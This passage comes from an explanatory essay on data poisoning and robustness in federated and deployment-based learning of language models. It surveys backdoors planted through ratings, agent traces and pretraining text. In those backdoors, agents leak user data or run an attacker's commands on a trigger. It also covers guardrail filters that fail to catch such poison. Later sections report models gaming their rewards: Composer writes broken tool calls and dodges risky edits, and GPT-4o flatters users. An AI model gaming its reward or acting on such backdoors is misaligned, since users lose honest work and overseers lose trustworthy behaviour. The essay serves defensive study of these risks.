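Later tests are not reassuring either. Tripathi and colleagues ran seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, and Krum averaged 26 to 28% accuracy, worse than the coordinate-wise median. Their own rule, which compares each update with the directions in which the model moved in earlier rounds, helped against attacks that departed from those directions. It had no consistent advantage against min-max or contributors who trained on wrong labels. *FedSECA* (2025) tested ten robust rules against seven attacks on three datasets, with only two dishonest contributors in each, and found that existing rules failed in at least some cases.

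Yue and colleagues likewise found a weakness in every defence they tried. They proposed that the server switch between several rules during training, which improved both average and worst-case results. They then designed an attack that did 5 to 15% more damage than earlier ones.

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, learn how much weight to give each contributor during training. The server adjusts the weights to reduce the overall error, while capping each weight and limiting how many can be above zero. On MNIST with 200 contributors, 40% of them dishonest, this method did better than the rules they compared it with. In a smaller run with ten contributors, the dishonest ones' weights stayed close to zero. But the attackers in these runs sent reversed gradients, which are much easier to recognise than small deviations.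 The cap is still a useful idea because it limits what any one contributor can gain, as fair meiosis limits what an allele can gain.

### A small trusted dataset

The rules so far compare contributors with one another. A server with some clean data of its own has an outside reference. The best-known rule of this kind is FLTrust:

1. The server trains on its small dataset and obtains its own update.
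2. It gives each contributor a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the contributor's update and its own. The score is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, and the server counts negative scores as 0.
3. It rescales every update to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score.

An enormous update gets no extra influence from its size, and the method gives no weight to an update that points the opposite way from the reference. The method doesn't need an honest majority because the reference comes from the server.

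But the trusted dataset now has a great deal of influence. If it contains no examples of a language, an honest update from someone who writes in that language may be nearly at right angles to the server's update and get almost no weight. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, reduce this problem by turning each update part of the way towards the trusted direction instead of discarding it. They report good results even with very uneven data and a high proportion of attackers, but whoever assembles the trusted data still chooses the direction.

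Mouri and colleagues object that holding such a dataset breaks a basic principle of federated learning, that the server stores no client data. The objection is weaker when a developer can write or buy suitable examples, but harder to answer for private messages or medical records, where realistic examples are the data that contributors want to keep private. Zhang, Yang and colleagues instead use a few contributors (at least two) known to be honest as the reference. They also report that existing methods based on trusted data become much weaker against attackers who alternate between honest and dishonest rounds.

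### Sybils: one attacker with many accounts

Every guarantee above depends on how many contributors are dishonest, so one person can undermine it by registering many fake contributors, which security researchers call Sybils. Mouri and colleagues note that an attacker can run Sybils on emulators or virtual machines, although each additional one raises the risk of detection by the service's checks.

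Robust rules can make Sybils (multiple accounts run by one person) more effective. In federated averaging, someone with 600 real examples gains nothing by splitting them among six accounts, because the six shares add up to the same total. A median ignores the number of examples, so the same person counts six times. With the nine contributors above, four extra accounts sending −1 would move the median from +1 to −1. Without a reliable way to check identities, a rule that counts contributors equally lets people gain influence by opening more accounts.

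Zhang, Yang and colleagues observe that malicious updates tend to resemble one another more than honest ones do, so a server could give less weight to suspiciously similar updates. But attackers can add random variation to their updates. Honest people with similar habits also send similar updates, so the server might treat a group of speakers of a rare language as one person with many phones.

### Secure aggregation hides the individual updates

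Nearly all these defences require the server to examine individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. In a common design, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel in the total.

Suppose phones A, B and C have updates of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. A and B share the mask 7, A and C share 3, and B and C share −4. In each pair, the phone named first adds the mask and the other subtracts it. A sends 0.2 + 7 + 3 = 10.2, B sends −0.1 − 7 − 4 = −11.1, and C sends 0.1 − 3 + 4 = 1.1. Nobody can learn anything useful from any one of these numbers, but they add up to 0.2, the correct total. Real systems use much larger random numbers and can recover when a phone drops out.

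The server can compute an average from the total, but not a median, a Krum score or a trust score. It could ask the phones to limit the size of their own updates, but a hijacked phone would ignore the request unless the system required a cryptographic proof.

One compromise is to apply secure aggregation within small groups and a robust rule to the group totals. This is bucketing again, and it has the same weakness, since one attacker can spoil a group's total. Using smaller groups lets the method withstand more attackers but reveals more about each member.

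Adding noise for privacy creates a related conflict with robustness. In local differential privacy, each contributor adds random noise to its update before sending it. If the noise triples the standard deviation of the honest updates, their variance rises ninefold, and so does the squared error that the guarantee permits. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) found in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* that when the noise is already strong, adding more narrows the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. With weaker noise, privacy and robustness still conflict. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better model, because a model that has learned little can do equally badly on both kinds of data.

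Another option is to use sealed hardware, as Gboard's newer system does. A program running inside it could examine each contribution and apply a robust rule while the operator saw only the result. Contributors would have to trust the hardware and the published program, whereas with masks their privacy depends mainly on the cryptography. The rule would still have to distinguish attackers from honest people with unusual data.

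## How easily are deployment traces and user feedback poisoned?

When a system pools traces and ratings, the central process computes the model update from them, so a contributor can't send a made-up update as a hijacked phone can in federated averaging. The developer's settings also limit how far any one example can move the model. An attacker has to act through prompts, files, reactions and ratings that look like ordinary use.

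The developer can also read this content before training on it, which a server using secure aggregation can't do. But more people can contribute to a trace than to a phone's update, including anyone who writes a web page, code or software output that the agent reads. A harmful example may also look harmless on its own. Robust aggregation rules offer little help, because a poisoned example can produce an update that looks ordinary.

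Researchers have tested these attacks in laboratories, mostly on models with up to 13 billion weights, which are small by current standards.

### Good ratings for false answers

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the replies, as any user can. The model writes the replies, so the attacker can't submit a false statement with a good rating. Instead, the attacker uses prompts that make the model about equally likely to give a true answer or a false one, and rates the false answers highly. Both answers need to be likely because the attacker can't reward a false answer the model never gives, and rewarding one it always gives would teach it little.

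The main experiments used Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights, and a training method called KTO, which makes well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The researchers built a set of 2,000 rated replies, 10% poisoned and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. One of the false claims was that an invented animal exists. Before training, the model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the poisoned prompts included the question the attacker wanted to influence. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

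Each question had two options, so a model that guessed would choose the false claim half the time. At 51%, the model no longer favored the true claim, and at 65% it had come to modestly favor the false one.

The effect mostly disappeared when the model had to answer in its own words. On the invented animals and on false financial news, it went back to its original answers, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The training method could teach false facts. When the researchers wrote the false answers directly into 10% of 2,000 examples, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended replies. Limiting the attacker to prompts and ratings prevented most of this repetition.

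Insecure code was the exception. After training on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, the model wrote code that skipped a standard security check in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does sometimes is easier than replacing a fact it has learned. If so, coding agents are among the more exposed systems, because a model has usually been trained on plenty of bad code and needs little further training to produce more of it.

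The training method also matters. The researchers repeated the invented-animal test with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. They report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended answers. They call this comparable to the KTO result, which seems to overstate the similarity.

The dilution test used false financial headlines. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% for the untrained model. Across the mixtures tested, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. One determined user could easily supply 100 ratings, and limiting ratings per user would bring back the problem of fake accounts.

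### A planted phrase rewarded along with a correct answer

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies distributed reinforcement learning on machines run by different people. The machines exchange answers as text, and each one scores the pooled answers and trains its own copy of the model.

The weakness comes from applying a single score for each answer to every token in it. Suppose twelve answers to a maths problem are pooled. Three come from an attacker, who gives the correct solution but adds an irrelevant phrase. Of the nine honest answers, three are right and six are wrong. Half the answers are right, so after the usual scaling each right answer scores +1 and each wrong one −1. The phrase appears only in answers that score +1, while the answers without it average −1/3. Training therefore makes the phrase more likely, even though it didn't help solve the problem.

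Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking. A useless or harmful mutation can spread because it sits close to a helpful one on the same chromosome. Chromosomes swap segments during meiosis, which eventually separates the two mutations, but no similar process separates the words of an answer. A program that scored each token separately could reward the solution without also rewarding the phrase, but Blagoev and colleagues consider this impractical because the scorer would already have to be very good at the task.

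The strength of the effect depends on how many answers in the group are right. If a share $s$ of them score 1 and the rest score 0, each right answer counts for $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$ after scaling, and the average push towards the right answers, taken over the whole group, is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}} = \sqrt{s(1-s)}.$$

The push is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all of them are. An attacker who supplies every answer to a question can choose the mix, adding deliberately wrong answers so that the poisoned ones score better by comparison. Dropping the division by the spread, as Cursor did, changes the push to $s(1-s)$, which is also largest when half the answers are right.

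In the main tests, one of four machines was malicious, so a quarter of the answers were too. The honest models had 1.5 billion weights. Each attack ran five times for 100 rounds of training, with and without two filters:

| What the attacker planted | Effect on honest models without a filter | Likelihood filter | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In nearly all answers by about round 40 | Stopped it | Stopped it |
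| A false sum | In about 90% of relevant answers | Did not stop it | Effect lasted until about round 50, then faded |
| An outside code library | In over 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long but correct answers | Answers more than doubled in length | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The likelihood filter runs each incoming answer through the receiving machine's own copy of the model and rejects the answer unless every token is among the model's 50 most likely at that point. This takes little compute, but it works only when all the machines have the same model. The false sum passed because a wrong digit is still a fairly likely continuation of a sum.

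The judge, a separate model with 14 billion weights, reads each answer and sets the reward to zero if it classifies it as malicious. In a separate check, it accepted about 4% of the answers with the planted phrase and 2% of those with the false sum. It also rejected about a quarter of the good solutions in a standard maths dataset, a high error rate for a filter. A judge with 32 billion weights accepted 96% of the good solutions but also 37% of the answers with the planted phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the mathematics and ignore irrelevant additions.

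Neither filter stopped the long answers. The attacker had asked the trained model each question 80 times and submitted the longest correct answer, so every token was likely and the reasoning was sound. A length limit would help, but the right limit depends on the task, and some legitimate problems need long answers. None of the attackers tried to evade the filters, for instance by adding text meant to sway the judge.

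An attack's success also depends on how the system divides up the work. When each machine answered its own questions, the false-sum attack remained almost as effective with a smaller share of malicious machines, but when several machines answered each question, the planted phrase failed to spread at very low shares. Mixing contributors within each group therefore seems an easy precaution.

Even a developer that runs all its own machines, as Cursor did, may collect traces in which an agent has read text written by strangers. If the developer gives each trace a single score, every action the agent took before a good result gets credit for it.

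### Traces collected in a poisoned environment

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained agents to imitate traces of other agents at work. In a poisoned trace, the agent meets a trigger, such as particular text on a web page, sends the user's private information to an outside address, and then carries on with its task. An agent trained on enough of these traces does its job normally but leaks information whenever the trigger appears.

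Poisoning 2% of the traces was enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time. In a collection of 4,000 traces, roughly the number used for a simulated shop assistant, 2% is 80 traces.

In another experiment, the attacker could change only what an agent encountered, rather than add traces to the training data as before. The developer collected traces from a strong model, and some of the pages and tools that model used contained hidden instructions. The strong model obeyed them, and a smaller model trained on its traces learned the behaviour. With 5% of the traces poisoned this way, the shop assistant leaked information every time it met the trigger. With 2.3% poisoned, a web-browsing agent did so about 92% of the time. This experiment comes closest to the risk for deployed agents, because the attacker needs neither an account with the developer nor access to its data.

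With 5% of the traces poisoned directly, a shop assistant with seven billion parameters leaked almost every time, while one with three billion leaked 47% of the time. On airline tasks, which neither model had trained on, the larger one still leaked 82% of the time and the smaller one 1%. The larger model seems to have learned a more general rule.

Boisvert and colleagues emphasise that poisoned agents did better at their jobs than the original models, which would make a developer less suspicious. In the hidden-instruction test, for example, the shop assistant's success rate rose from 23% to 44%. But the improvement came from training on useful traces, not from the poison. With directly poisoned data, the assistant completed 35% of its tasks when 5% of the traces were poisoned and 42% when none were. A developer with no clean version to compare against would see only the improvement over the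 original model.

Screening the traces before training did not work. The researchers tried two guardrail models, which companies use to detect harmful content. On directly poisoned data, one flagged 7.0% of the poisoned web-browsing traces and 7.7% of the clean ones. It flagged none of the poisoned shop-assistant traces and 1.7% of the clean ones. The other model flagged fewer than 1% of either kind. In the conference version, Boisvert and colleagues (2026) report that four guardrail models failed.

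General-purpose models did better in some tests when they judged an agent's actions as it worked. GPT-5 mini caught every leak by the web-browsing agent and raised no false alarms, but for the shop assistant it caught none and had a false alarm rate of 89%. Full GPT-5 caught 29% of the web-browsing agent's leaks and 23% of the shop assistant's. These results are too erratic to rely on, though newer models may well be better judges.

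Poisoned traces are hard to filter out, largely because agents normally send data to other computers. Whether doing so is harmful depends on what the user asked for, so a filter has to compare the action with the request and the rest of the trace. Checking that the agent completed its task is not enough, because an agent can leak data and still complete the task. Such a trace would probably score well in reinforcement learning, but Boisvert and colleagues tested only imitation learning.

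### Does a larger system dilute the poison?

Honest data from millions of users may not drown out a few bad examples. It can when the server averages everyone's contribution in one step, because each contributor's share shrinks as others join. But training on examples takes many steps, and more data usually means more steps.

Suppose training handles $B$ examples at a time, averages the changes they call for, and multiplies the average by a step size $\eta$. If each of $N$ poisoned examples calls for the same change $g$, together they move the weights by about

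$$N \cdot \frac{\eta}{B}\, g.$$

With 32 examples per step, a poisoned example counts for 1/32 of one step whether the dataset contains 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Clean data weakens the poison only if it pushes the model the other way, or if having more data leads the developer to use more examples per step or take smaller steps. This leaves out a lot about real training, but it shows why a poisoned example's share of the dataset can be a poor measure of its effect.

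Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave larger models more text, as developers normally do. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install it, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, a share more than 20 times as large.

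They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to learning from feedback. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that trained it to comply when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The pattern also appeared in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

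If the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays the same while a system grows, attacks become easier, because the system takes in content from more places and an attacker still needs to get only a few hundred examples through. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push in one direction, while most clean examples concern something else and don't counteract them. This would explain the results of both studies. It would also mean that popular subjects are better protected than obscure ones. Many honest users will correct a false answer to a common question, but perhaps nobody else will ever type the attacker's trigger.

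The figure of 250 may not be a general threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that producing gibberish is much simpler than secretly stealing data, and that the leading models are far larger than any in the experiment. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

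In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and trained their models all the way to working agents. They poisoned only the initial training text and kept all later stages clean. When triggered, the backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, a model with 0.6 billion weights ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts. The share was 52% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 93% for one with four billion. Without the trigger, the models almost never ran the command.

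These figures are for a trigger that could occur naturally on the user's computer. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the comparison shows that larger models were more vulnerable, but it doesn't show that the attack survives dilution with more clean data. The 93% result took about 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times the 420,000 tokens in the 2025 study's 250 documents. At the lowest rate Hu and colleagues tested, one token in 200,000, the poison came to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 2025 study's total, and the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time.

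A larger system does seem to dilute poison that lowers a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. Perplexity rose by roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and on how long it has trained, so the damage falls towards zero as the poisoned share shrinks. Clean text counteracts this kind of poison in everything the model learns, whereas a backdoor needs to change only what happens after its trigger.

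### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German words. Every request for a list included the name "Michael". They then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. Such training can pass on a trait because a model often picks up habits from the output of another model with the same starting weights, even when the output seems unrelated to those habits.

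After training on the 5,000 lists alone, the second model never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction to use German. After this addition, the second model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

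Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a model assigns credit. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so either could be the reason for the German. The model attributes it mainly to the task, so no German appears on ordinary questions, which don't involve that task. The clean lists have the same task without German, which rules out the task and leaves the name.

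They put this into a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. The paper uses illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. At those values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of about 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. If the clean data are unrelated, $q$ is zero and $L$ stays at 3%. A high $L$ also requires enough poisoned examples, because with only 100, no quantity of clean data can raise $L$ above about 6%.

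The experimental results are broadly consistent. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. The effect also occurs without a teacher model. In one test, 600 examples with outdated bird names made a model answer like someone from the 19th century about 8% of the time when the trigger was present. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised this to 72%.

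In these tests, more clean data did weaken the backdoor once there was less than one poisoned example per training step on average. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which clean data weakened an attack. In one, poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a backdoor that worked regardless of the request. So the number of poisoned examples is often a better guide to whether an attack will work than their share of the data. The share can still matter, depending on what the model learns from the clean data and how the developer trains on them.

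Auditing each customer's traces separately could miss a backdoor. A developer might train a test model on one customer's traces, find nothing wrong, and add them to the pool. Other customers' traces, with similar tasks but no trigger, could then supply the contrast that makes the backdoor emerge. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify the source, such as unusual templates, but they haven't tested this. They used small models and poisoned data they made themselves, so it is not yet clear how often backdoors would emerge this way with real traces.

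### Poison spread over several training stages

Developers usually fine-tune a model in stages. They might first train it to imitate good answers, then train it on people's preferences between pairs of answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that poison more than one stage. The attacks planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests when they included a trigger phrase.

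When only the imitation stage was poisoned, the backdoor worked at first, but clean preference training (DPO) reduced its success rate to nearly zero. Poisoning a small share of the preference data as well restored the backdoor. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples in the imitation stage had no effect after clean DPO, but poisoning 0.5% of those examples (about 22) and 1% of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 100%.

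Sanderson and colleagues compare this with putting all the poison into the preference stage, where poisoning 1.5% of the data gave 93%. They treat both attacks as using 1.5% poison, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so the comparison is only rough. Splitting the poison also adds little here, because the preference stage alone was already vulnerable.

The combination mattered much more in another pipeline, where a reward model learned people's preferences and reinforcement learning then trained the main model to get high scores from it. Poisoning only the reward model's data had almost no effect, even at 5%, and poisoning only the imitation stage also failed. Poisoning both worked in the larger models but not in the smallest. The researchers call this the "single-attacker illusion", because testing either stage alone would suggest the system was safe.

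The attacks reinforced each other when they used the same trigger, but when two attackers worked separately with different triggers, the later attack dominated. Running clean DPO between the poisoned imitation stage and the poisoned reward model largely suppressed the backdoor, and the later poison couldn't restore it.

Clean training suppressed this backdoor, but the command-running one in the experiments by Hu and colleagues survived imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning. In both cases, the DPO stage used preferences about harmful requests. Those preferences directly oppose a backdoor that makes a model comply with such requests, but have little bearing on one that makes an agent run a particular command. This probably explains part of the difference. If so, clean training mainly removes the behaviours it addresses. The results of Boisvert and colleagues fit this pattern, since more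 than 90% of the attacks still worked after they retrained backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples.

A model that keeps learning from deployment goes through many more stages than these. In the nearest experiment, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2026) trained models on a series of tasks and corrupted the data for just one (*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*). The models became worse at tasks they had already learned and less able to learn new ones, but this was general damage from corrupted images, not a backdoor. In a loop like Cursor's, honest users would have a chance to overwrite a backdoor every few hours, and the attacker would have a chance to renew it. Whether the backdoor survives probably depends on whether honest users ever come across the trigger.

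## Can the learning agents bend the process with no attacker present?

Most of the attacks so far needed someone who wanted the model to change. But a deployed model writes much of the trace it later learns from, and other copies may read what it writes. It can therefore shift its own training without outside help, and usually without anything we would call a motive.

Learning agents could bend the process without an attacker in three ways, some of which require much stronger assumptions than others. A behaviour can exploit a gap in the rules for collecting and scoring data, which has happened in at least two commercial products. A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Researchers have produced this effect many times in the laboratory, and OpenAI has reported a related effect in ChatGPT that was milder and visible. Finally, an agent might want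 its successors to share its goals and act to bring that about. Nobody has shown this happening through training, and the case for it rests on argument.

### Broken tool calls and convenient questions

When Composer needs to read a file or run a command, it writes a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format that other software carries out. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never brought a negative reward.

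Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1, and the model succeeds with probability $p$. An honest attempt is then worth

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

on average, while a broken call is worth 0 because nobody counts it. The broken call wins whenever the chance of success is below one half. Training never rewarded it directly. Training made failed honest attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all the options add up to one, the option that training never touched became more likely. Cursor's repair was to count broken calls as negative examples. If they score −1, any attempt with some chance of success is better.

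In a subtler case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so code it didn't write could not count against it. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is vague, and Tab's reward also favours holding back doubtful suggestions, which works as intended. But a quirk in Composer's reward function meant the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, and its editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not intervened.

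Jackson and colleagues don't describe the quirk, but a simple rule could behave this way. Suppose the system scores each edit against the average recent edit and gives each question a score of zero. Edits worse than average then always score lower than a question. Once the model stops making them, the average rises, and edits that used to be good enough fall below it. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

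Both behaviours fit the definition of capture, since each became more common because of how it was scored, not because it served users. Jackson and colleagues think the risk is greater when a model learns from deployment, because the model can learn to exploit every step from data collection to reward logic. They also argue that cheating is harder to get away with in deployment. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are trying to get work done and notice when they don't, so each attempted cheat exposes a flaw that can be fixed.

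The argument that a higher reward means a better model seems right, but it holds only if the reward captures what users want, and both cheats arose where it didn't. An annoyed programmer affects the next checkpoint only if the system measures the annoyance or an engineer looks for it, and in the editing case somebody was watching the right chart.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

Cursor's argument also depends on users disliking the cheat. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A week after the release, it wrote that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

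The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (quoted in Willison, 2025).

An extra reward can do this without altering the old one. Suppose the main reward marks a flattering answer down by 0.2 compared with a frank one, while user ratings mark it up by 0.3. If the ratings have weight $w$ in the total, the flattering answer's advantage is

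$$-0.2(1-w) + 0.3w = 0.5w - 0.2,$$

which becomes positive once $w$ is above 0.4. Any other small change that favours agreeable answers lowers that threshold, so a set of changes can tip the balance even if none of them would do it alone.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers found the model slightly "off", but the company launched it because A/B tests with users gave favourable results, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. The tests' measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The reward and the final check therefore had the same weakness, because both measured what people liked at the time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

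Users did expose the problem, as Cursor's argument would predict, but by complaining in public. Their ratings had helped cause it. Unlike the attacker who praises false answers, users did not need to rate dishonestly. How much the ratings contributed is less certain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published an experiment that separates the ratings from the other changes.

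### Goblins in ChatGPT

A quirk of this kind can also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and a reward meant to encourage its style happened to favour metaphors about goblins and other creatures. According to OpenAI figures reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

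The habit did not stay in Nerdy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the personality, and it describes a loop:

1. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained the creature words.
2. The model used those words more often in its training attempts.
3. Some of those attempts went into the examples that models imitate during fine-tuning.
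4. The next model used the words more readily still.

OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It had already retired the personality in March 2026, and it removed the faulty reward. OpenAI's tracing of its own data is decent evidence that outputs from one setting ended up training the rest, though OpenAI doesn't say how much of the spread came from reused data and how much from reinforcement learning alone.

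Goblins were easy to deal with in one respect. Anybody can search a dataset for the word.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some traits leave nothing in the training data to search for, such as the German that Clarke and colleagues passed on through lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) had already described the basic effect. A teacher model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student model trained on them came to prefer owls too.

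In the later *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), each teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 nano and wrote 30,000 number sequences. The researchers discarded any that broke a strict format and kept 10,000. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal had no comparable effect.

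More worrying traits passed in the same way. Training GPT-4.1 on insecure code is known to make it misbehave broadly, so the researchers used a model trained this way as a teacher. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to innocent questions almost 10% of the time, against less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic test, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems. The researchers removed every wrong answer and anything another model flagged as suspicious, 56% of the material in all. Students trained on the rest gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, including a few that recommended murder.

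The hidden signal seems to be statistical patterns rather than disguised references to owls. Neither human readers nor language models could reliably find the trait in the data. Showing a model the same numbers in its prompt, without training it on them, had no effect.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why this can happen. A version for squared error is short. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and let the teacher acquire its trait through a small change $\Delta_T$. On some unrelated input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ holds the slope of each output with respect to each weight. One gradient step of size $\eta$ that makes the student imitate the teacher changes its weights by

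$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student never moves against the direction the teacher moved, whatever the input was about. If the teacher took a gradient step towards some goal, the student also steps towards that goal, except in the rare case where the overlap is exactly zero.

For example, a model with two weights might output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The teacher acquired its trait through a weight change of (0.2, 0.1), so its output on the unrelated input (1, 1) is 0.3 higher than the student's. Training the student on that output for one step, with a step size of 0.1, changes its weights by (0.03, 0.03). This change points in a different direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two is positive (0.009).

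The formula also implies that if a model learns from data it wrote itself, $\Delta_T$ is zero and imitation passes on nothing. This is reassuring for loops like Composer's. Composer trains on traces that its current version wrote, or very nearly, so only the reward can favour one trait over another. The risk is higher when a developer trains a general model on the output of a specialised version of that model, as apparently happened with Nerdy. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If Cursor later trained the common model on traces from those versions, the theorem's conditions would be met quite well. That last step is conjecture, as Cursor has not said it plans to do this.

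### Must the teacher and student share a base model?

The theorem applies when both models start from the same weights. Consistent with this, traits in the first experiments passed between copies of one model but not reliably between different models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI built both from the same starting weights.

Later results disagree, partly because the studies used different kinds of data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass three animal preferences through numbers between an OLMo and a Qwen model, in both directions, and found no transfer. Five of the six results were close to or below the level before training, and the largest rise was from 11.9% to 13.2%. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used far more data, a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A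 Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, but it had done so in none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run, though smaller repeats showed the same gap.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition most systematically in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used families of small models, mostly with 160 million weights, that differed in their random starting weights or in the order of their training data. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

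| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same finished model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Chance alone would rarely put more than about 2% of students in the last row above every control, so a shared starting point is not necessary, but it makes the effect much larger. The strongest transfers between different models tended to come after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

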